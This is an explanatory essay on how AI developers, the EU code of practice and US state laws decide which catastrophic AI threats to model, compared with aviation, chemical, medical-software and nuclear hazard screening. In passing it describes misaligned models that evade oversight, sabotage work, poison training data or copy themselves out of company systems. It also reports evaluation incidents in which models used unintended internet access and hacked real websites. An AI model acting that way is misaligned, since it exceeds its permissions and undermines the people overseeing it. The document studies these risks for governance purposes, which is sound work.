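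Anthropic's August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In his newsletter review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were still missing from the core threats. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice the company needed to deal with them. OpenAI and Meta include cyberattacks. Their lower or vaguer severity thresholds probably explain the difference better than any disagreement about probability, since nobody doubts that cyberattacks happen.

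### How a threat can fail without being unlikely

The three companies agree on biological weapons and on little else.

| Threat | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Included | Included | Not on the minimum list |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Included |
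| Models that evade oversight or sabotage work | Research | Included, tiers mostly exploratory | Partly included | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Included, threat models unfinished | Emerging | Not on the minimum list |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, exploratory | Not a listed domain | Not on the minimum list |

Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate for a list based on severity alone, yet no company has a finished threat model for them in its framework. OpenAI puts them in its Research Categories for two kinds of reason. The first concerns the chance of success, since an attacker would need fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of secret expertise. The second is that much of the relevant information is classified, so the company can't fully study the threat outside a classified setting. Meta stresses the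 shortage of materials, which an AI model's advice would do little to relieve.

Scarce fissile material lowers the risk of an attack by making it less likely to succeed, while secrecy only makes the risk harder to assess. If a company counts both as reasons to set the threat aside, it can't tell afterwards whether it did so because the threat was improbable or because it was hard to study.

The measurability criterion also led OpenAI to reclassify some threats from misaligned models. OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy" as a single category. In 2025 it kept self-improvement on the tracked list and moved two other parts to its research categories: the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and the ability to survive, make copies and acquire resources. OpenAI explained that the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that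 tracked categories receive. Meta has a similar list of emerging risks, which includes models that copy themselves out of the company's systems and drone swarms under AI control.

A threat on a research list still gets much more attention than one that is dropped. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for its Research Categories, work on ways to test for them and publish summaries where feasible. Some of these categories already affect what the company requires. For example, if a model reaches the High threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Measurability therefore determines which threats get routine tests, but a threat that fails that criterion can still be studied in detail.

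By contrast, the "net new" criterion, read plainly, excludes the earlier example of an attack whose yearly chance AI raises from 1% to 1.1%, because attackers could already cause the same outcome. But if the model also makes the attack cheaper, an analyst can describe the outcome as "this attack at this cost" and it qualifies. As with splitting scenarios, the answer depends partly on how the analyst words the description.

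That flexibility may be deliberate, because a strict reading of "new" would exclude much of what AI is likely to change first. Most of the cyber scenarios in Meta's framework are familiar crimes that AI would make much faster or cheaper, such as large-scale scams. In another scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find.

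The last test, "instantaneous or irremediable", removes harms that build slowly and that people could still stop. Meta says that it handles these through other safety processes. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a slow harm gives people time to notice and respond. But an analyst applying the test has to predict whether a remedy would work, so a framework can depend on judgements about probability even if its criteria leave out the word "probable".

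### Persuasion: tracked, dropped and partly restored

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much these criteria can matter. In its first framework, from 2023, the company tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It would have rated a model's persuasive ability as critical if the model could create content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

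The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, removed the persuasion category. OpenAI explained that the framework was for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content comes from. OpenAI said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations.

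OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Its reference to severe harm suggests that it saw no sufficiently direct route from a persuasive model to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion might also have failed because opinions change slowly and people can respond. OpenAI did not argue that large-scale manipulation was unlikely.

It also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, although these are meant for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. The Research Categories do include nuclear weapons and self-copying models. Persuasion was removed from the framework entirely, along with the commitment to further threat modelling.

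In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a societal response, but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from dealing with its own models. His objection is strong because cyberattacks also need a response from outside the company, including from software makers and the police, and OpenAI still tracks them.

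The subject reappeared in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", which the Governance Framework lists among the systemic risks that OpenAI covers. The category, which is also in the EU's code of practice, includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, and it has no table of capability tiers for manipulation like those for the other risks. It says it estimates severity and probability for the other three risk categories, but its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage. It also expects that monitoring for misuse after deployment may work better than testing models beforehand.

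Researchers can still measure some kinds of persuasion before a model's release. For example, they can have the model and a skilled human argue for the same position with different groups of people, then compare how far opinions move. But OpenAI's second criterion requires tests that closely track the severe harm, and many steps separate a changed opinion from mass death. Anyone who wants persuasion back on the tracked list has to explain those steps, such as how a shift in opinion would lead to political violence, and show that the harm would be large enough.

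OpenAI dropped persuasion under the pathway rule, which sets no minimum probability, and restored it in a document designed to meet legal requirements. Neither decision depended on a probability screen. A team that adopted the same rule to protect unlikely threats could also end up dropping persuasion.

### Threats that nobody has spelled out

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also dropped one of the first version's five main elements, a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The revision's change log doesn't mention the removal. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

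The change follows from the new criteria, which require a threat to have an identifiable pathway and a workable test, so an unidentified threat can't qualify. OpenAI does promise to review its tracked categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and accepts that it can't claim to have anticipated every one. These promises are less specific than a commitment to an ongoing search for unidentified threats.

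Mowshowitz thinks a list of well-described threats can mislead the company that wrote it. His main example is the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's systems. It then argues that the risk from each is low and that its threat modelling is sufficient, so the overall risk from misalignment is low. Mowshowitz calls the list useful and even necessary, but doesn't accept that ruling out those eight pathways rules out all others.

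He compares the problem to testing a machine learning model. Developers hold back some data during training because good results on examples used in training reveal little about how the model will handle new ones. Similarly, if Anthropic designed its defences with the eight pathways in mind, their success against those eight is weak evidence of how they would perform against a ninth.

Mowshowitz also gives an example of what the list could miss. The August threat model concentrates on deliberate harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He contrasts this with a series of failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the harm, he says, was incidental, including damage to the training process. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice every surprise. He says that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006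 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, and that the company found out only through a later review.

The companies have a reasonable defence of short lists. Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces stronger safeguards than spreading effort thinly across many, and that those safeguards often help with other threats. For example, a monitoring system built to catch one kind of sabotage may catch another that nobody thought of. Meta wants criteria it can implement and use to base decisions on evidence. Without a defined scenario, testers have no test to run, and outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its commitments.

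Mowshowitz needs such definitions too. In the same review he wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a model seems to have crossed one harmlessly, because that is the point of a commitment. A company can do that only if it has specified the threat in advance. His objection is strongest against inferring that the total risk is low because these eight pathways are low-risk. It gives companies a reason to look for other pathways and to allow for undiscovered ones when they estimate total risk, but not to stop writing detailed scenarios.

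The pathway rule also has a weakness unrelated to probability. A team can remove every likelihood test from its triage and still miss a catastrophe because nobody could describe it. The severity-only rule would let in a warning with no mechanism, like scenario F, but the team would then have to work out what to model. OpenAI's Research Categories come closest to accommodating such warnings. If someone has named the threat, they give analysts time to look for a pathway before the company decides whether to track it.

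## What laws and codes require before likelihood is estimated

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic wrote their own criteria for choosing threats, and each can rewrite them. The law now limits that freedom somewhat. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must model four kinds of threat, however unlikely they think those threats are. California's law defines the catastrophes it covers but lets developers choose which scenarios to study. Neither the code nor California's law sets a minimum probability, although both contain terms that a company could treat as one.

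### The steps in the European code

Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks". A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread damage in the EU. Almost any such risk is possible, and the article doesn't explain how a company should choose which ones to assess.

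The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a method for choosing which threats to model. The code was published in July 2025, and the European Commission describes it as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while others must show this another way. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

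A signatory works through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

| Step | What the company has to do | Role of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | Search for systemic risks, and add four that the code specifies | No probability test |
| Write scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Describe how each identified risk could come about | None stated |
| Model the risk (Measure 3.3) | Work out the pathways from the AI model to the harm | None stated |
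| Estimate the risk (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Required |
| Decide (Measure 4.1) | Determine whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable | Considered alongside the model's capabilities |

The parts of the analysis may overlap, and companies may have to repeat them. A company that finds a risk unacceptable adds safeguards and starts again by identifying risks, so an estimate from one round could influence what it looks for in the next. On the first pass, though, the company makes formal estimates only for risks it has already identified and turned into scenarios.

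The estimate can be in numbers or words. A company can pair a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, describe a risk as unlikely but high-impact, or give a single score such as "moderate". With a single score, a reader can't tell whether the risk is moderate because the harm is unlikely or because it would be limited.

Probability may also have little effect on the final decision. Companies must normally sort each risk into tiers based on what the model can do, but adding risk estimates to those tiers is optional. However, they must consider the earlier estimates when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate a model's abilities.

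### Four threats that every signatory must model

The code specifies four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
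- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

Measure 2.1 does not exempt a company that considers one of these risks improbable. Even if a company puts the yearly chance of losing control of its model at 1 in a billion, it still has to write scenarios, test the model, trace the pathways and make a proper estimate before it can report that the risk is very low.

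This is more demanding than the pathway rule that OpenAI and Meta use. Samwald and colleagues define risk modelling as specifying pathways, so a signatory works out the pathways for the four listed threats while modelling them. In effect, the drafters did the first round of triage themselves by choosing these threats. Their choice mattered in practice because modelling manipulation became compulsory for signatories three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

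However, the four categories are broad, and each could contain hundreds of scenarios. Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number at an appropriate level of detail, where "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing systemic risk. The company therefore has to triage again within each category and, like the British planners, could leave out the most extreme scenarios as too unlikely. Regulators might object that this selection was not appropriate, but Measure 2.2 doesn't explicitly require a worst case. A company could comply with the fixed list and still miss a threat like scenario C.

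### The open search

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks outside the four categories. They start from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animals. They also consider past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

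A company decides which of the resulting risks are systemic by considering the nature of each one. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at least as advanced as those of the best existing models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and people who use the model.

Six other characteristics contribute to the judgement. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, develop faster than people can respond, set off further risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors to do disproportionate damage. None of these measures probability, and several are typical of rare, extreme disasters. OpenAI and Meta use speed and irreversibility as an entry requirement, whereas here they only strengthen the case for including a threat.

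Companies also have to consider the sources of each risk, including the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. These affect the chance that someone attempts an attack and the chance that it succeeds. A company therefore gathers some of the evidence for a probability estimate while it is still identifying risks, but no rule sets how improbable a threat must be before the company can stop considering it.

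The search may also turn up threats that nobody had described in advance. Companies must include open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour when they test a model. This partly replaces OpenAI's search for unknown risks, which it has dropped, although a test can reveal only what a model does, not everything people might do with it.

### How the selection rule changed in 2025

An earlier draft of the code gave companies more room to screen out risks by likelihood. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), signatories would have selected risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation" and then analysed the severity and probability of those risks. "Significant" could refer to the size of the harm, its likelihood or both, so a company could have dropped an improbable threat without recording a probability.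 The final text has no such general test, although a risk's impact on the EU market must still be significant.

The March draft also divided risks into a compulsory list and an optional one. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described how the optional list would have worked. Companies would have considered an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but selected it for study only if it was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

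In the final version, every signatory must carry out the open search, but the link to advanced capabilities is still required, so CDT's main objection still applies. A very widely used model can spread an old harm, such as discrimination, on a new scale without any new ability. CDT also disputed the assumption that discrimination has little to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

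CDT also worried that companies would omit risks, because outside assessors would have examined only the risks a company had selected. The final code requires a company to tell the AI Office how it searched for risks as well as what it found. This gives the regulator a chance to notice a missing threat, which readers of a company's public framework often don't have.

### How probability can still enter early

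The European Union's Act uses the familiar definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. Under this definition, a threat with no chance of happening is not a risk. A company could cite that to argue for excluding improbable threats, but the definition sets no minimum for probability or severity, so it fits the expected-loss rule better than a probability floor.

Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* criticises the definition for borrowing from legal and actuarial traditions that assume people can foresee harms and reasonably assign probabilities to them. The article argues that AI, especially large general-purpose models, complicates both assumptions. This matters less for the four listed threats, which a company has to model before it makes the formal estimate, than for the open search, where the company may have to judge an unfamiliar threat with very little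 information.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", but Samwald and colleagues did not include foreseeability among their three essential characteristics. They added a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, for the appendix that contains those characteristics and the fixed list. Under the recital, companies should interpret the appendix in good faith where it is unclear, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

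A company would find it hard to use this recital to drop one of the four listed risks, because there is little doubt that the list includes them. It might use the recital in borderline cases, for example to argue that a particular cyberattack is not the kind of large-scale attack that the list covers. Doubt is much more common in the open search, where a company deciding whether an unfamiliar harm would have a "significant impact" could reasonably consider how likely the harm is.

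Under another recital, on proportionality, the degree of scrutiny should match the risk, so a company might write one short scenario for a threat it considers remote and ten detailed ones for a threat it considers likely. But the company has to guess the size of the risk before doing the study meant to measure it, so an informal judgement about likelihood can determine how much evidence the formal estimate rests on. The same recital describes assessment as iterative and continuous, so a company could reduce this problem by starting with a modest study and extending it if the results are worrying.

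The precautionary principle, however, in its usual form, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to ignore a serious threat. In the code's precautionary recital, signatories recognise the principle's importance, particularly where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment. They also accept that they should consider where AI development and adoption are heading when they identify risks. A company should therefore not dismiss a threat merely because today's models can't carry it out or because it has never happened.

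This is a stronger reason to keep threats that lack evidence than threats with small probabilities. It supports keeping a threat like F, which has no probability estimate, at least until someone has looked for a pathway. It gives less support for keeping E, whose chance is 1 in a billion a year, if that figure is reliable. The March draft was more explicit, with a drafting principle that called for stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm" as well as for risks in higher tiers. The final recital on proportionality doesn't repeat that phrase.

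### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It doesn't prescribe a sequence like the one in the EU code. It influences triage mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk.

An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the core of that definition as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a developer or regulator can't reach the total by adding up many small harms. The floor is still low enough to include scenario B, whose 300 deaths fell short of the 1,000-death floor.

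The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, lists the kinds of model behaviour that the law covers. They overlap with the EU's four risks but are narrower in places:

| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity floor | Significant impact on the EU market, with no number | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such weapons |
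| Cyberattacks | Large-scale attacks, including those by people whom a model helps | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Included | Included if a model evades its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Included | Not listed |

The difference over cyberattacks affects common scenarios. The ransomware group described earlier uses AI to write malware and phishing messages but directs the attack itself. If such a group caused a large enough disaster, it would fall within the EU's cyber category but probably outside California's, because people supervised the attack. This exclusion isn't based on likelihood, since criminals who use AI as a tool are among the easiest attackers to predict.

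California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harms to which AI adds little. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition leaves out risks from publicly accessible information, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The first exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If a model repeats instructions that a terrorist could find on an ordinary website, it doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law, however likely an attack may be.

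New York's legislature first passed its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with a narrower standard for liability than SB 53's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the everyday sense of "probable", this would be a very strict test of likelihood, since few catastrophes would be a probable result of releasing a particular model.

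Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's approach, so the original bill's wording is not a guide to the current law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

### Whether "foreseeable" and "material" set a minimum probability

SB 53 doesn't define either word with a number, so a court would probably look at how other areas of law use them. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), a man sued after a car hit the telephone booth he was standing in. The California Supreme Court explained that an event can be foreseeable without being more probable than not, as long as it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a thoughtful person would take it into account.

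Foreseeability in this sense involves likelihood, but how likely a danger must be depends on what a sensible person would do about it. People take precautions against house fires even though they don't expect one this year. A thoughtful developer might likewise take account of a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million deaths while ignoring the same chance of a minor fault.

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would anticipate, so a company can't make a threat unforeseeable by cancelling its own search for threats. This standard is harder to apply to new kinds of threat, because there may be no settled view of what a competent developer would notice.

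"Material" is an established term in American securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors about material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court decided whether merger talks were material by balancing the probability of the merger against its magnitude. Applied to AI, that test would work much like the expected-loss rule. A large enough catastrophe could be material even at a low probability, and scenario C would be a much stronger candidate than D, which is more likely but far smaller.

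Courts might read SB 53's "foreseeable and material" differently, since these cases concern negligence and investors rather than AI safety. In the cases, both terms leave room to consider likelihood, but they tie it to how bad the harm would be or to what a reasonable person would do. A developer would therefore struggle to justify a fixed probability floor under either term, such as dropping every threat below 1 in 10,000 a year whatever the death toll.

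The law also uses "material" in a sense unrelated to probability. A model must *materially contribute* to the deaths or damage, which concerns how much of the harm is due to the model. A company that rejects a threat as "not material" should therefore explain whether it considers the risk too small or the model's contribution too minor. An outsider would check the first claim against estimates of probability and harm, and the second by comparing what an attacker could do with and without the model.

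### Enforcement since August 2026

European regulators have only recently gained the power to enforce these rules. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The power over new models took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

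The rules for judging the code have also changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the Act's obligations, monitor whether they achieve their objectives, and publish its assessment of their adequacy. The Commission could use such a review to address the gap in Measure 2.2 by explaining which scenarios a company should write within each of the four categories.

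Following the code is not conclusive proof that a signatory has complied with the Act. The most useful evidence about triage will be in the confidential reports that companies submit before releasing a model. Each report has to describe how the company searched for risks, what its modelling found and why it accepted the remaining risk. If a company modelled only the more common attacks in a category, the AI Office should be able to see that from the report.

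California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its stated method of choosing threats, but does less to correct a poor method that the company follows.

Spotting a threat that a company has left out also takes people who know what to look for. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting warned that the AI Office's staff were too few and too busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what those developments meant for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100 people.

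## How aviation, chemical, medical and nuclear safety screen hazards

Safety rules for aircraft, chemical plants and medical software screen hazards by severity first, while nuclear engineers drop some hazards because they are too rare. None of these fields ignores probability altogether. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other events are. Industries differ in whether they consider severity or probability first, and their reasons show which practices an AI developer could borrow.

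### Aircraft: classify the effect, then limit the probability

To get an airliner design certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft, such as braking or displaying airspeed, and sorts these "failure conditions" into classes by their effect. The class determines the highest probability the FAA will accept for each condition.

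| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
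| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figures come from FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the regulation. The regulation, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), contains no such figure for catastrophic failures. It requires them to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition with a 1 in a billion chance per hour would have about a 9% chance of ever happening across that fleet.

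The billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

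1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The British officials set the total allowed probability of catastrophic failure first and then divided it among the failure conditions. This avoids a problem with the probability floor, which a team can get around by splitting one threat into hundreds of variants that each fall below it. The British method still depends on the list of conditions being short. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, the total would be ten times what the officials meant to allow.

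Under these rules, a manufacturer can't leave a catastrophic failure out of its analysis because it looks rare. It has to demonstrate that the failure is rare enough for the design to pass, and the FAA expects more extensive analysis where the effects are more severe or the system is more complex.

The FAA also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on calculated failure probabilities. Engineers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and no such failure may be catastrophic. Even a part that fails once in a trillion hours needs a backup if losing it would bring down the aircraft. Failures that share a cause count as one, so two pumps that depend on the same pipe don't count as backups for each other, because a burst pipe would disable both.

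The FAA may make an exception for a single point of failure if the failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen, or if it would be catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions. Other regulations cover certain failures, such as an engine throwing out fragments of its rotor. Manufacturers therefore still have to judge plausibility, but they must persuade a regulator that they are right. An AI developer that writes its own criteria usually doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

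The 2024 revision added a conditional probability test for pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together, where one of the two could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The manufacturer must now show that once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Earlier rules had allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft with such a pair based on the low probability of both failures alone.

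Even in this data-rich industry, the FAA sometimes doesn't rely on probabilities. It considers numerical estimates of pilot error infeasible. It requires particular design features for some evacuation equipment because it found that too many factors affect an emergency for anyone to determine the odds. Complex software has too many possible states to test exhaustively, so manufacturers can instead follow a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements, design and code. The more severe a malfunction would be, the more rigorous that process must be.

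### Chemical plants: a worst case and a more likely one

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many industrial sites to work out how far a chemical accident could spread. The EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), which the agency has amended several times, apply to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each site must analyse a worst-case release, however improbable. For a toxic gas stored under pressure, the steps are roughly these:

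1. Find the largest amount that any single vessel or pipe holds.
2. Assume that all of it escapes at ground level within 10 minutes.
3. Assume a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so that the gas disperses slowly.
4. Use the highest daily temperature of the past three years.
5. Calculate how far the gas travels before its concentration falls to a limit set for that substance.
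6. Estimate how many people live within that distance in any direction.

A tank holding 20 tonnes would therefore release 2 tonnes a minute. The owner cannot count alarms, automatic valves or anything else that needs power or a person to operate it, so the EPA in effect treats the failure of these active safeguards as certain. A wall around the tank counts only if it would survive the accident.

The EPA has chosen a standard severe case that every owner can calculate and an inspector can check, which leaves little room to argue about which extremes are plausible. The case is less severe than the worst accident anyone could imagine, because it covers only one vessel and takes into account written limits on how full a tank may be. A site with ten tanks, for example, doesn't have to consider all ten bursting at once.

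Sites with more than the lowest level of hazard must also analyse an alternative release, which has to be more likely than the worst case and, if possible, serious enough to reach beyond the site. Examples include a split hose, a leaking weld or an overfilled tank. Owners can assume typical weather and working safety systems, and they must consider their accidents over the past five years. They have to judge only that one event is more likely than another, without calculating a probability. This is much easier than deciding whether an event's chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

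The worst-case scenario shows which neighbourhoods might need to evacuate, while the alternative scenario draws attention to the hoses and welds that are more likely to fail. A site that prepared only for a burst tank might overlook a leak from one of these parts.

The worst-case analysis is also used for triage. An industrial process qualifies for the lightest set of duties, called Program 1, if even its worst release would not reach a public place. It must also have had no accident in the past five years that caused death, injury or environmental clean-up off-site, and its owner must have coordinated emergency procedures with local services. Such a process is excused from further study mainly because its worst release would do little harm to the public, regardless of how likely that release is.

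An owner may have to repeat the worst-case calculation for every covered process, and for several substances within one process, according to the EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed*. Owners can manage this because the EPA specifies most of the inputs, lets them use its published guidance for the calculation, and doesn't require them to know how often tanks burst.

### Medical software: assume that the program fails

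IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers software in medical devices. It sorts software into three safety classes, A, B and C, and manufacturers have to develop software in the higher classes more carefully. In the original 2006 edition, if a software malfunction could cause a hazard, the probability of that malfunction "shall be assumed to be 100%".

The IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), which gives guidance on software risk, explains this number. Software doesn't wear out, so it doesn't fail at random as a valve does. An engineer can test thousands of valves to measure how often they break, but a programming error is in every copy of the program from the start and causes trouble whenever someone enters the input that triggers it. Because the probability of such errors is hard to estimate, the guidance tells manufacturers to concentrate on finding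 the ones that could cause harm and, in most cases, to judge those risks by severity alone.

If a manufacturer applied the 100% assumption to its whole risk analysis, it could hardly sell any software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication. The patient is harmed only if the staff miss the mistake and the patient reacts badly. If, to use invented figures, the staff miss it 1 time in 10 and the patient reacts badly 1 time in 20, the program's failure leads to harm 1 time in 200. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards group, explained that the 100% figure was meant for choosing the safety class, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

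The standard's first amendment, the IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), changed how manufacturers choose the class. They now consider whether the risk would still be unacceptable after safeguards outside the software have done their work:

- Class A: the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Class B: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
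- Class C: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

When choosing the class, manufacturers still set the probability of software failure at 1, but the amendment lets them estimate the probabilities of the events that follow instead of assuming that everything else fails too. Suppose a software fault could make a pump deliver a fatal dose. If the manufacturer adds a separate mechanical limit on the flow, and this makes the remaining risk acceptable, the software can move from class C to class A.

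The Johner Institute accepts this assumption for choosing the safety class, but wants manufacturers to use realistic figures in the risk assessment. It argues that testing and experience in use can set an upper limit on failures, and that well-tested new software should fail in no more than about 1 in 100 uses. It adds that nobody would demand a 100% assumption for human error, which is also hard to estimate. Treating the safety class differently makes sense because the class determines how thoroughly the manufacturer will develop and test the software, so much of the evidence doesn't exist yet when the manufacturer has to choose. An AI team deciding which threats to model also has to choose before much of the evidence exists.

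The 2015 text is still current, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition might not appear until 2029. An earlier draft had asked whether a hazardous situation "can" lead to unacceptable risk, and the institute complained that this counted probability twice, in "can" and in "risk". AI developers who ask for "plausible" threats have much the same problem.

### Nuclear plants: discard what is rare enough

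A nuclear accident can begin outside the plant, with a flood, a tornado, a plane crash or an explosion at a nearby factory. There are many such hazards, and a full analysis traces each one through the plant's pumps, power supplies and backup systems. Nuclear engineers therefore discard some hazards early because they are expected to occur less often than a stated frequency.

When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviews nearby hazards, it aims for a chance of about 1 in 10 million a year that an accident near a plant will cause a radiation dose above the legal limit. It can accept an estimate of 1 in a million if there are good reasons to think the true figure is lower. The 2009 edition of a widely used standard from two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, lets analysts drop an external hazard if a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts the chance of damage to the reactor core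 below 1 in a million a year. In its 2002 guidance on man-made hazards, the International Atomic Energy Agency noted that some countries used 1 in 10 million per reactor per year.

These thresholds apply to different events, so they are not directly comparable. All are far below the illustrative floor of 1 in 10,000 that removed scenario C, which had 100 million deaths and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. None of them would exclude C. A probability floor can therefore keep rare catastrophes like C, but a floor this low is useful only if analysts can estimate chances of 1 in a million.

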